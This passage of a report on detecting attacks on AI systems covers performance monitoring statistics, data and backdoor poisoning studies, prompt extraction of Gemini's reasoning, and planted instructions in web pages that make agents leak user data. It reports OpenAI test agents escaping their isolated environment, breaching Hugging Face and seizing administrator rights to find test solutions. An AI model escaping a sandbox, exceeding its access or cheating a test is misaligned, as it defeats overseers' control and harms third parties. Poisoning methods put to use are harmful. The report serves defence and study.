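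Even then, Article 15 probably wouldn't cover the company with the image filter, because filtering pictures for social networks isn't among the Act's high-risk uses. Comiter, however, wanted regulators to make security programmes mandatory for government systems and high-risk private systems, and gave content filters as an example of high-risk private systems.

Estonia's version of ETSI's standard has been valid since 31 December 2025, and iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a catalogue entry, shows that Slovenia adopted the standard in January 2026. These adoptions are some sign that the standard is spreading, but little evidence of what companies do. ETSI set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for countries to adopt it, so the national bodies were following a schedule, and a company in either country can still ignore the standard. Audits would be better evidence.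 ETSI has a companion specification for assessing whether an AI system meets the standard, and an assessor who follows it could at least ask to see the inventory and the logs.

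## The case for monitoring the system's performance

An image filter can let banned pictures through even when its owner's inventory is complete and its access logs contain nothing unusual. Performance monitoring looks directly for wrong answers. Whenever a banned picture gets past the filter, the filter has wrongly allowed it, and that answer passes through the company's own servers.

Comiter defines an AI attack as the deliberate manipulation of a system to make it malfunction, so a successful attack changes the system's behaviour. Comiter also concedes that attackers can exploit an AI system's weaknesses without hacking it, which means intrusion monitoring may have nothing to detect.

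The definition leaves out theft, which doesn't change the system's answers, so the argument is strongest for tampering and input attacks. Wrong answers help the company detect an attack only if someone recognises them, so the argument's practical value depends on how well an operator can do that.

### Researchers who start from behaviour

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) states the position in its title. The paper covers malicious code in model files and tests models that developers download from public sites such as Hugging Face. Most scanners read the file and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, but attackers evade them by using other functions that do the same job. The researchers' tool, ModelShield, runs the model in an isolated process and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. It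 then compares these requests with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour.

ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 145,000. One of them, which gave an attacker remote control of the computer, had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Four scanners that read files caught between 29% and 93% of the 41. These percentages exclude any malicious models that ModelShield missed, and it does miss code that stays inactive during the test, so Ali and Case still want scanners that read files. ModelShield monitors what a model does to a computer, not whether its answers are right, so it is related to performance monitoring but isn't an example of it.

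AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, may cause harm through a combination of steps. Reading private files and sending messages are often both part of an agent's job, but an agent that reads a private file and then sends a message may be leaking the file. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) calls monitoring during execution a "critical backstop" against such attacks. In its experiment, a monitor that tracked sensitive data and checked each use of a tool blocked 87% of unauthorised uses, but attacks still succeeded 23% of the time.

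In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that operators of applications built on language models should treat attacks as "expected operational conditions" and keep monitoring after deployment, because no large program is free of defects. They also want operators to log who changes a model file, so they see no need to choose between the two kinds of monitoring. They do not cover attacks during training.

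### Insiders and public websites

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI blamed a change to Grok's prompt, the company's standing instructions to the chatbot. In a statement published by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for such changes. The Decoder reported that xAI then restored the earlier prompt.

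An employee with access to the prompt doesn't have to break in, but people will see any change in what the chatbot tells them. In this case the public monitored the answers. xAI promised a team to work around the clock on bad answers its automated systems missed. The insider also made detection easy by affecting answers to questions about other subjects. A change that affected only one rare question might have lasted much longer.

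Outsiders can also try to influence a model through public training data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat Russian disinformation. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. A chatbot may cite a page to dispute it, so a citation doesn't prove that the chatbot accepted the page's claims. But reading the chatbots' answers is one of the few ways to find out whether the campaign worked.

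### Checking answers against fresh labels

The most direct way to measure performance is to have staff label a random sample of recent pictures without seeing the filter's decisions, then count how often their labels differ from its decisions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practitioners' writing, notes that this kind of method detects a drop in performance directly but depends on having the correct answers.

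Take a less accurate filter than the earlier one, which normally gets 5% of pictures wrong. Its owner labels 2,000 pictures a week, which takes under three hours at five seconds each. In a normal week the staff find about 100 errors. The error rate in the sample varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.49 percentage points

If an attack raises the error rate to 8%, the staff find about 160 errors. The rise of three points is about six standard deviations, too large to be chance. So a few hours of labelling would reveal an attack that damaged the filter for everyone.

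Now suppose the attack makes the filter fail completely on a class of pictures that makes up 0.1% of traffic, such as advertisements for a particular weapon. That adds about 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate, or 0.2 of a standard deviation. The staff would find about two more errors than usual, in a count that often varies by ten.

### Adding up small changes

A moderate but lasting rise in errors can also stay below the alarm threshold. If the filter's error rate goes from 5% to 5.5%, a weekly alarm set at three standard deviations would take about eight months to go off, on average. The *cumulative-sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, finds such changes sooner by adding up the excess from week to week:

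Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − e₀ − k)

Here eₜ is this week's error rate, e₀ is the normal rate, and k is an allowance for small variations. The total S starts at zero and never falls below it. It grows when the error rate exceeds the normal rate by more than k, and shrinks otherwise. The company raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h.

The next table uses invented error rates, with e₀ at 5%, k at 0.25 points and h at 2 points.

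| Week | Error rate | Change before the floor at zero | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | −0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.7% | +0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 5.4% | +0.15 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 6.0% | +0.75 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 5.2% | −0.05 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 5.8% | +0.55 | 1.85 |
| 7 | 5.6% | +0.35 | 2.20 (alarm) |

No single week comes near the three-standard-deviation threshold of about 6.5%. With these settings, the test would detect a lasting rise to 5.5% after about eight weeks on average, and would raise a false alarm less than once in five years if the filter were working normally.

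The company also has to protect its baseline, e₀. If it keeps recalculating e₀ from recent weeks, an attacker who poisons the data slowly can raise it along with the errors, and the sum may never reach the threshold.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI systems, recommends the cumulative sum for subtle, gradual changes. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies it to a model's confidence. If a model gives each of a hundred pictures an 80% chance of being banned, about 80 should turn out to be banned, and the test raises an alarm when the model's probabilities stop matching what happens. An operator could use this to find a filter that had become overconfident, even if most of its verdicts were still right. But this research concerns drift, and the test may do worse against an attacker who knows about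 it.

### Counting small groups separately

The cumulative sum doesn't help much with the weapon advertisements, because two extra errors a week fall well inside the allowance. The company needs to record the class of each labelled picture and count the errors for each class.

This may not require more labelling. The weekly sample contains two weapon advertisements on average, so three of them turn up in about a week and a half. If the filter normally gets 5% of them wrong, the chance that it gets three in a row wrong is

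0.05³ = 1 in 8,000

Three errors in a row in one class are good evidence of a failure, and the same 2,000 labels already contained that evidence. A company monitoring 1,000 classes of this size would still see such a run by chance about once a month, so it should check a few more pictures from the class before reacting.

Partial failure is harder to detect. Suppose the attack raises the error rate on the class from 5% to 20%. With 60 labelled pictures from the class each week, the company would normally expect three errors and could set the alarm to go off at nine. It would then have about an 87% chance of catching the attack in any given week. To find 60 such pictures by random sampling, the staff would have to label about 60,000 a week, which is full-time work for two people. The same labels would cover every other class of that size, though with 1,000 classes the company would get about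 three false alarms a week.

If customers tag their uploads by category, the company can use the tags to find the 60 pictures and label them in five minutes. It can't rely on the filter to find them, because a filter that fails on weapon advertisements may not recognise them.

The same problem arises in medicine. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), the researchers used the cumulative sum to monitor sensitivity, the share of cancers that the system finds. They simulated 200 batches of 1,000 cases by resampling existing data. The test detected lasting drops quickly, with few false alarms. But when the researchers changed the data for particular age groups only, overall sensitivity fell only slightly on one of the datasets, even for some large changes.

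All of this assumes that the company has thought of the right groups. It can count errors by age or type of picture, but it can't count errors on pictures that contain a backdoor's trigger unless it knows what the trigger is.

### Monitoring without fresh labels

A company can compare this week's verdicts with those from a reference week without labelling anything. Suppose the filter handles 2.3 million pictures a week and normally bans 3% of them. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares it banned in the two weeks, p the share across both, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of pictures. The difference in standard deviations is

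z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

If the share goes from 3% to 3.05%, z is about 3.1, enough to set off a common alarm, but the filter has banned only about 1,150 more pictures than usual, which ordinary drift could easily cause. With so many pictures, almost any change in the outside world is statistically significant, so the company should also decide how large a change has to be before it matters. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* similarly warns that such tests need no labels but may find shifts that don't affect the model's performance.

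The company can test the inputs too. A program can convert the pictures into numbers, as Chen and colleagues' detector does, and then measure how far this week's collection is from the reference collection. One such measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which would be zero if the two collections came from the same distribution and the company had unlimited data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* cites a study that combined this measure with the cumulative sum to monitor systems that diagnose COVID-19 from audio recordings.

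Another option is to run a second, independently built model on the same traffic and track how often the two disagree. This is more informative if the models don't share training data, because poisoned data could otherwise corrupt both.

Security agencies and standards bodies recommend some of these checks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners in several other countries. According to ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security*, the guidelines advise developers to monitor a deployed system's behaviour and data drift, and to log its inputs. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, an April 2025 specification that preceded the European standard, lists "Monitor the system's behaviour" among its 13 principles.

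Human audits can find failures that nobody thought to count. An auditor might read customers' complaints, look at pictures on which the two models disagree, and notice that several wrongly allowed pictures have the same odd border. A labeller who sees one picture every five seconds probably wouldn't notice that the pictures share a border. But auditors choose cases because they look suspicious, so the company can't use their findings to estimate the overall error rate.

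### Testing a new model on old pictures

Fixed test inputs are most useful just before the company switches to another version of the filter. The pictures stay the same, so drift in the traffic can't explain a change in the answers. Comparing both versions on the same pictures also removes much of the random variation.

Suppose the old and new filters disagree on 60 of 10,000 test pictures, and the new one is wrong on 45 of those and right on 15. Its error rate is only 0.3 points higher. If the company had tested each version on a different random set of 10,000 pictures, that difference would be about one standard deviation. But if neither version were better, the 60 disagreements should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven is

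(45 − 15) / √60 ≈ 3.9 standard deviations

from even. The company should find out what the 45 pictures have in common before it releases the new version. It should also keep the test set secret, because an attacker who has it can make sure that a poisoned model still gets those pictures right.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) explain in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* that a similar comparison can identify poisoned training data. If a company starts with clean data and later adds a batch that makes the model less accurate on clean test examples, the batch is suspect. The method is much harder to use if the poison may have been there from the start. It may also miss a backdoor, since the attacker tries to keep the model accurate on clean examples.

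AI News reports that ETSI's European standard treats retraining on new data as releasing a new version, which requires new security tests. Under that rule, the company could make this comparison each time it retrains the system on new data.

### False reports to Gmail

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can report that a message is or isn't spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on experience at Google, describes how advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

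The spammers used a reporting button that Gmail offers to everyone, so they didn't need to break in. They did need to submit a great many reports, because honest users were also training the filter, and the volume made the attempts visible. Monitoring a system's inputs has its clearest advantage against attackers like these, who can't succeed without acting on a large scale.

Bursztein doesn't explain how Google noticed the attempts or whether any of them made the filter worse. The case is therefore good evidence that an operator can detect mass manipulation of feedback, but not that a rise in the filter's errors revealed the manipulation. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had already shown that the danger was real, at least for simpler filters. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make one called SpamBayes useless.

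Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply. Before launching a new classifier, the operator should run it on live traffic without acting on its answers and compare them with the old classifier's. The new classifier should also pass a test on a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest signs of manipulated feedback to look for, such as a sudden 400% increase in five-star ratings from one region, or ratings that arrive at fixed intervals.

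Google had more complete success with its cloud service, where it monitored rented computers rather than a model. When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, criminals began using stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency on Google's machines. Google hadn't predicted this, but an existing anomaly detector picked it up because mining uses a computer very differently from ordinary work. Bursztein reports that Google used the detector to curb the attacks and warn customers whose machines the criminals had taken over. For this reason, Bursztein calls anomaly detection a first line of defence against new attacks.

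Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a more recent attack, in which attackers sent more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini, Google's language model, to try to steal its internal reasoning. Gemini usually shows users only a summary of this reasoning. The attackers tried to make it reveal the full version across many tasks, apparently to train their own model to reason in languages other than English. Google reports that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but doesn't describe the signals those systems used.

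The attack on Gemini was model extraction, so the attackers didn't need to open any of Google's model files. They weren't trying to make Gemini give wrong answers, so its error count could have stayed normal throughout. Google Threat Intelligence Group advises other companies that offer models as a service to monitor access to those models for patterns of extraction.

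## Do attackers have to break in?

The spammers who sent false reports to Gmail and the attackers who queried Gemini used services that Google offers to the public, so there was no intrusion to detect. In several recent incidents the attackers did have to break in. But researchers have shown how to poison a model without entering any of its owner's computers.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download models and datasets. In July 2026 an intruder entered some of the servers behind the site, read some internal datasets and obtained several company credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company could tell that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent, but it didn't know which model the agent used or who was running it.

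On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the intruder was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks for the test. The models were supposed to work in an isolated environment where they could only install software packages. They found an unknown flaw in the server that supplied the packages, used it to reach the internet, and looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face.

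The agents got in by uploading datasets that exploited two flaws in the software Hugging Face's servers use to process uploads. The first flaw exposed passwords and source code, and the second let the agents run their own commands on a server, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Data screening that looks for mislabelled pictures wouldn't have helped, because the danger lay in how the files made the software behave. The upload itself was also permitted, since any user may upload datasets. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that the systems that process datasets get almost no security scrutiny.

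The agents' later actions were much more conspicuous. They used stolen credentials to take control of several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They also registered devices on the company's private network 181 times, often under new names. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk by OpenAI, reports that the agents went from their first foothold to administrator rights on multiple clusters in less than 13 hours.

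### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face collects security records from its servers and uses a language model to separate likely attacks from routine activity. The system raised the alarm because several weak signals appeared together.

Invented figures show why this works better than reacting to each signal. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers, and on any given day each one has a 1% chance of an unusual login, a 1% chance of an unusual request for a password and a 1% chance of running an unfamiliar program. Each signal alone would produce about ten false alarms a day. If the signals are independent, the chance that one server shows all three on the same day is

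0.01³ = 1 in 1,000,000

so the company would get such an alarm about once in 1,000 days. Real signals aren't independent, because a software update can easily cause all three, but the combination is still far stronger evidence than any one of them.

Hugging Face's system detected a wider attack but didn't mark the alert as critical, so it didn't page the on-call staff immediately. The company said it lost valuable time as a result. It was also a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

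The dates below come from Willison's timeline and from Hugging Face's second report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security researcher Bruce Schneier reproduces that report's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The date of entry is an estimate, counted back from the end of the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents at OpenAI first reach the internet, indirectly, through the package server |
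| 26 June | Agents exploit another flaw and can run commands on that server |
| 4 July | Their activity overloads the server; OpenAI fixes the flaw and revokes the stolen credentials |
| 9 July | First recorded action in the campaign against Hugging Face |
| About 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's network |
| 13 July | Last recorded action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion; OpenAI asks whether it was affected |
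| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the attack on its own package server |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its agents were the intruder at Hugging Face |

The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's network. Detection took less time than that, since some of it passed after the alert. That is fast enough to limit a theft, but the agents had administrator rights well before the end of the first day, so an alarm on the second day would have been too late to prevent that.

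OpenAI took longer to understand what was happening on its own servers. Its agents had been reaching the internet for more than five weeks when they overloaded the package server on 4 July. The outage, a performance anomaly in ordinary software, led OpenAI to the compromise. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but within days the agents had found another way in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reports on OpenAI's technical review, says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI finally connected its agents' activity to the Hugging Face breach when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

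Checking the answers of models hosted on Hugging Face would have revealed nothing, because the agents were there to copy files. At OpenAI, a successful theft would probably have shown up as a higher test score, which researchers could easily have attributed to a more capable model.

### What the logs contained

Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 recorded events and later put the number at about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. The investigators reconstructed the actions from the agents' own logs, which they retrieved from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base, and then matched them with Hugging Face's records. The number therefore shows how active the agents were, but it is little evidence of how much of that activity Hugging Face's monitoring detected. An attack that left no such logs would be much harder to reconstruct.

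Hugging Face's own logs were hard to read. The agents had split up, compressed and encoded the material they sent, so a routine search found only a fraction of the credentials they had exposed.

The company compared its published software with the expected versions and found it clean. It also inspected every source-code repository that the agents could have changed, and found no unauthorised change that had reached customers. In its first disclosure, it reported only "no evidence of tampering" with the public models and datasets. The summary of the second report goes further and says that the agents affected no customer content except five datasets, which seem to have contained the test's problems and solutions, but it doesn't explain how the company established this for the public models. A match between every model file and an older fingerprint would be stronger evidence than a lack of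 suspicious log entries.

It's also hard to be sure how much the agents copied. Network records showed no sign of a large transfer, but a set of test answers may be small, and the agents sent some material through Hugging Face's own site. The accounts also changed during the investigation. OpenAI first said the models had taken the solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face later said two attempts to enter its main production database had failed.

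On the whole, the incident supports Comiter's premise. The agents had to pass through servers that Hugging Face controlled, and its monitoring detected them there. But most of their attempts failed, and each failure was another chance to detect them. Someone who already had a working password could have copied the same five datasets with far fewer actions.

### A software package and a scheduling system

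Many companies train image-recognition models with software from the firm Ultralytics. On 4 December 2024, an attacker got a version containing a hidden cryptocurrency miner onto PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install packages. It stayed there for about 12 hours. Users noticed that the published package contained code missing from the public source. The firm then released a replacement, but it also contained the miner and stayed up for about an hour.

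Seth Larson (2024), in *Supply-chain attack analysis: Ultralytics*, written for PyPI, traces the attack to the automated system that turned the firm's source code into a package. Anyone reviewing the source would have found nothing wrong, and a customer who checked the new package's hash would have found that it matched, because the malicious version was the official one. Only Ultralytics had a chance to see the intrusion itself, while its customers could only see the result. Mining was easier for them to notice because it uses so much computing power, and a package that quietly copied datasets might well have lasted longer.

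Ray is an open-source program that spreads training jobs across a cluster of computers. It accepts jobs from anyone who can connect to it, and its developer, Anyscale, expected customers to keep it on a private network, but some left it open to the internet. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* (2024) reported that attackers had used such clusters unnoticed for about seven months to mine cryptocurrency, and that they could also reach models, datasets and passwords.

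The owners of the clusters could have seen unfamiliar jobs running on their machines, but an outside security company exposed the campaign. Many security scanners didn't flag the weakness because Anyscale disputed that it was one. So the attack passed through systems the owners could monitor, as Comiter's argument requires, but many apparently weren't monitoring them.

### The incidents nobody knows about

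These intrusions are known only because somebody found them, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose attackers break into 100 companies, half noisily and half quietly, and the companies discover 90% of the noisy break-ins and 10% of the quiet ones. The public record would then contain 45 noisy break-ins and 5 quiet ones. Anyone who studied it would conclude that 90% of break-ins are noisy, when only half are.

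The recorded durations are biased in the same way. The Ray campaign is recorded as lasting seven months because that is when Oligo found it, and an intrusion that has gone undetected for three years isn't in the record. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the intrusions they find, and few publish as much as Hugging Face did.

Incident records are also biased towards break-ins. An intrusion leaves logs and altered files for an investigator to find, while an attacker who works from public data may leave nothing that anyone would report. The records therefore can't show what share of attackers need to break in. Experiments provide the best evidence that some don't need to.

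### Buying expired web addresses

Some of the largest image datasets store web addresses instead of the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, with a caption for each picture. Developers who use it download the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the list was compiled. By then some of the websites have closed and their domain names are for sale. Whoever buys a name can put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will receive that picture with the original caption.

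Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domain names to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

A share of 0.01% can be enough. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) planted a backdoor in a model that learns from captioned pictures by altering 300 of its 3 million training examples. Together, the two results show that cost is no obstacle, but they don't prove that a $60 attack would succeed against a particular company, because the company may filter the pictures or use only some of them.

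An attacker can swap pictures in a dataset without breaking in, by buying the domain name that hosts them. The seller sees an ordinary purchase, and the developer's access log shows the company's own script downloading pictures as usual. The developer could detect the swap if the dataset's publisher had supplied a hash of each original picture, but a hash would also stop matching if a website resized or recompressed the picture for innocent reasons.

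The same paper describes a second attack, on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's operators publish snapshots of it at regular intervals, and many developers train on them. Because the schedule is regular, an attacker can predict roughly when the next snapshot will capture an article and change the article just before. Volunteers may remove the change within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. In this case the volunteer who reverts the change does notice the tampering, and the edit history is public, but the developer would have to compare the snapshot with later versions of the article to find the change.

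### Two hundred and fifty documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger language models are safer from poisoning because an attacker's pages make up a smaller share of their training data. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a short trigger phrase, then random words. The researchers wanted the finished model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

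One hundred documents didn't work reliably, but 250 did, for every size of model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text.

The result is a problem for any monitor that relies on volume. The false reports to Gmail were visible because there were so many of them. If the number of poisoned documents had to grow with the size of the dataset, attackers of the largest language models would also have to publish a conspicuous amount of text. But the number stays at 250, so one person could write the pages and put them on a few websites.

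Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to publish them and hope that the developer collects them and doesn't delete them as low-quality text. Pages that end in random words would be fairly easy to filter out. An attacker who wanted a more useful backdoor could write more natural pages, but might need more of them, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The largest model in the study was small by the standards of 2026, so the number of documents needed may not stay constant for the biggest models. Even so, the experiment removes the main reason for thinking that size alone would protect them.

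### The adversary's own aircraft

Poisoning must eventually reach the owner's training data, but an attacker preparing an input attack may not need any contact with the owner. Comiter's example is a military system that identifies aircraft by radar. An adversary that wants to fool it could try to steal the dataset, and intrusion monitoring might catch the theft. But the most important data are radar images of the adversary's own aircraft, which it can collect by flying them past its own radar.

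The adversary may even have a better dataset than the defender. The defender can record the adversary's aircraft only when they come within range, while the adversary can record them from any angle, in any weather, as often as it likes. The adversary can then train a surrogate model and look for changes to the aircraft that make the surrogate misidentify them.

Those changes are less certain to fool the real system. The adversary doesn't know how the defender's radar processes its signals, and it can test the altered aircraft only by flying near that radar, which would give the defender a recording of the aircraft. In experiments by Papernot and colleagues, many of the digits altered using a surrogate didn't fool the target. A spammer could tolerate such failures, but a pilot might not be able to. The defender might learn of the preparations through spies or satellites, but not from its own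 access logs.

### Captured devices

A captured device can give an adversary the real model, so they don't have to guess how it works. For example, a drone that has to keep working when it loses its radio link must carry its model on board. Whoever recovers the drone can try to read the model out of its memory.

The owner knows that a drone is missing but usually can't tell whether it sank, burned or reached a laboratory. An alarm inside the drone could signal that somebody had opened it, but only if the drone can still transmit, and a captor can work in a room that blocks radio signals. Encryption and self-erasing chips make the model harder to extract, but they don't show the owner whether someone has extracted it. The safest policy is to assume that the model on every lost drone has been stolen. That would be hard to sustain in a war in which an army loses drones every day, because all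 the drones of that type probably carry the same model.

Products on open sale are worse in this respect, because someone can buy a car and take it apart in a private garage without stealing anything the manufacturer could notice was missing.

### Who could have seen an intrusion

The table sorts these attacks by who could have seen a break-in or tampering. "Owner" means the owner of the dataset or AI system under attack. The Hugging Face intrusion therefore goes in the supplier's group, because the five datasets belonged to customers who stored them on Hugging Face's servers and could learn of the intrusion only if Hugging Face told them. Insiders, such as the intern whom ByteDance accused in 2024 of sabotaging its model training, don't clearly belong to any group. They already have access, so the owner can see what they do but has no break-in to detect.

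| Who could have seen it | Attack | What they could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Theft of a dataset or model from the owner's storage | Unfamiliar logins and unusual reading of files |
| Owner | Tampering with stored data or a model file | Unexpected writes and changed fingerprints |
| Owner | Use of an exposed training cluster, as with Ray | Jobs that nobody at the company had started |
| Owner, in part | Extraction of a model from a captured drone | The loss of the drone, but not the extraction |
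| Supplier | Theft of a dataset stored on another company's platform, as at Hugging Face | Stolen credentials in use and new devices on the network |
| Supplier | A malicious version of a software package, as at Ultralytics | A package that didn't match its source code |
| Supplier | A change to Wikipedia just before a snapshot | The edit, in the public history of the article |
| Nobody | New pictures at expired web addresses | No intrusion; only a lawful purchase |
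| Nobody | 250 poisoned documents on the attacker's own websites | No intrusion; only new web pages |
| Nobody | A surrogate trained on the adversary's own aircraft | No intrusion; the work stays with the adversary |
| Nobody | Extraction of a model from a car that the attacker bought | No intrusion; only an ordinary sale |

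## Does a compromised model perform worse?

When an attacker poisons a model without breaking in, the owner's logs contain no record of an intrusion, and the model's behaviour may be the only evidence. Performance monitoring can detect the poisoning only if the compromised model makes more mistakes than a sound one on inputs that the owner checks. Researchers have tested this by poisoning models and measuring how well the models still do their ordinary work.

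### Wrong labels and a white square

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared two kinds of poisoning on the same images. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets: MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothes. They trained three simple kinds of classifier: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which both add up weighted pixel values, and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

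For the first attack, they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. For the second, they stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom-right corner of the same share of images and labelled them all as class 0 (the digit zero in one dataset and T-shirts in the other). The table shows the worst result across the three poisoning rates.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy after clean training | Largest loss from wrong labels | Largest loss from the backdoor | Lowest attack success rate |
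|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 7.05 points | 0.25 points | 98.6% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 4.95 points | 1.15 points | 99.6% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.75 points | 0.50 points | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 5.00 points | 0.95 points | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 6.60 points | 3.30 points | 99.3% |
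| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 points | 0.70 points | 99.2% |

Accuracy measured on a fresh sample of 2,000 images varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. An operator would notice a loss of seven points immediately but could mistake a loss of 1.15 points for normal variation. In three of the nine backdoor tests on MNIST, accuracy rose slightly.

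There are exceptions in both directions. The 3.3-point loss on Fashion-MNIST is about 3.5 standard deviations, enough to set off a common alarm. The random forest's accuracy hardly fell when a fifth of its labels were wrong, so monitoring accuracy would not have revealed that someone had tampered with 1,600 training images. Missing this attack matters less, though, because the attacker hadn't achieved much.

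The arithmetic inside a linear classifier shows why a backdoor can cost so little. The classifier gives each class c a score

s_c = b_c + Σ w_ci × x_i

where x_i is the brightness of pixel i, w_ci is the weight that training has given this pixel, and b_c is a constant. The class with the highest score wins. In a handwritten digit the corner pixels are almost always black, with a brightness of zero, so their weights add nothing to the score. Training can make those weights large enough to turn any digit with a white square into a "0" and leave the verdicts on ordinary digits alone. A wrong label has a different effect, because it pulls the weights away from the values that suit similar digits with correct labels. In Fashion-MNIST, some shoes and bags probably extend into the corner, which may be why the backdoor did more damage there.

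These were small classifiers with a crude trigger, and the attacker controlled at least 5% of the data. But security researchers had already seen the same pattern in neural networks. At a December 2018 workshop, an IBM speaker warned that backdoored networks do well on standard test samples, according to the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019).

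### Agents that finish the job and leak the data

An AI agent can misbehave in more ways than a classifier. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that make an agent send a user's private information to the attacker's server whenever a trigger appears in a web page or a tool's output. They tested the agents on τ-Bench, which simulates customer-service tasks, and on WebArena, which has tasks on realistic websites. The share of tasks an agent completes is the equivalent of a classifier's clean accuracy.

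In direct data poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the recorded tasks that a developer uses to train an agent. The researchers added poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones from τ-Bench. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. The poisoned agents completed tasks about as often as agents trained on clean data.

An attacker can also publish a base model that contains a backdoor and wait for developers to build on it. In the experiments, the backdoor survived further training on clean examples.

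Environment poisoning, which the researchers introduced, needs no access to the dataset or the model. Many developers let a strong teacher agent explore websites and tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper agent on the recordings. The attacker hides instructions to leak data in a page that the teacher will visit. If the teacher obeys them, its recording teaches the cheaper agent to leak data too.

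| Benchmark | Poisoned share of training examples | Task success before training | Task success after training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 5% | 22.6% | 43.8% | 100% |
| WebArena | 2.3% | 0.6% | 16.3% | 91.7% |

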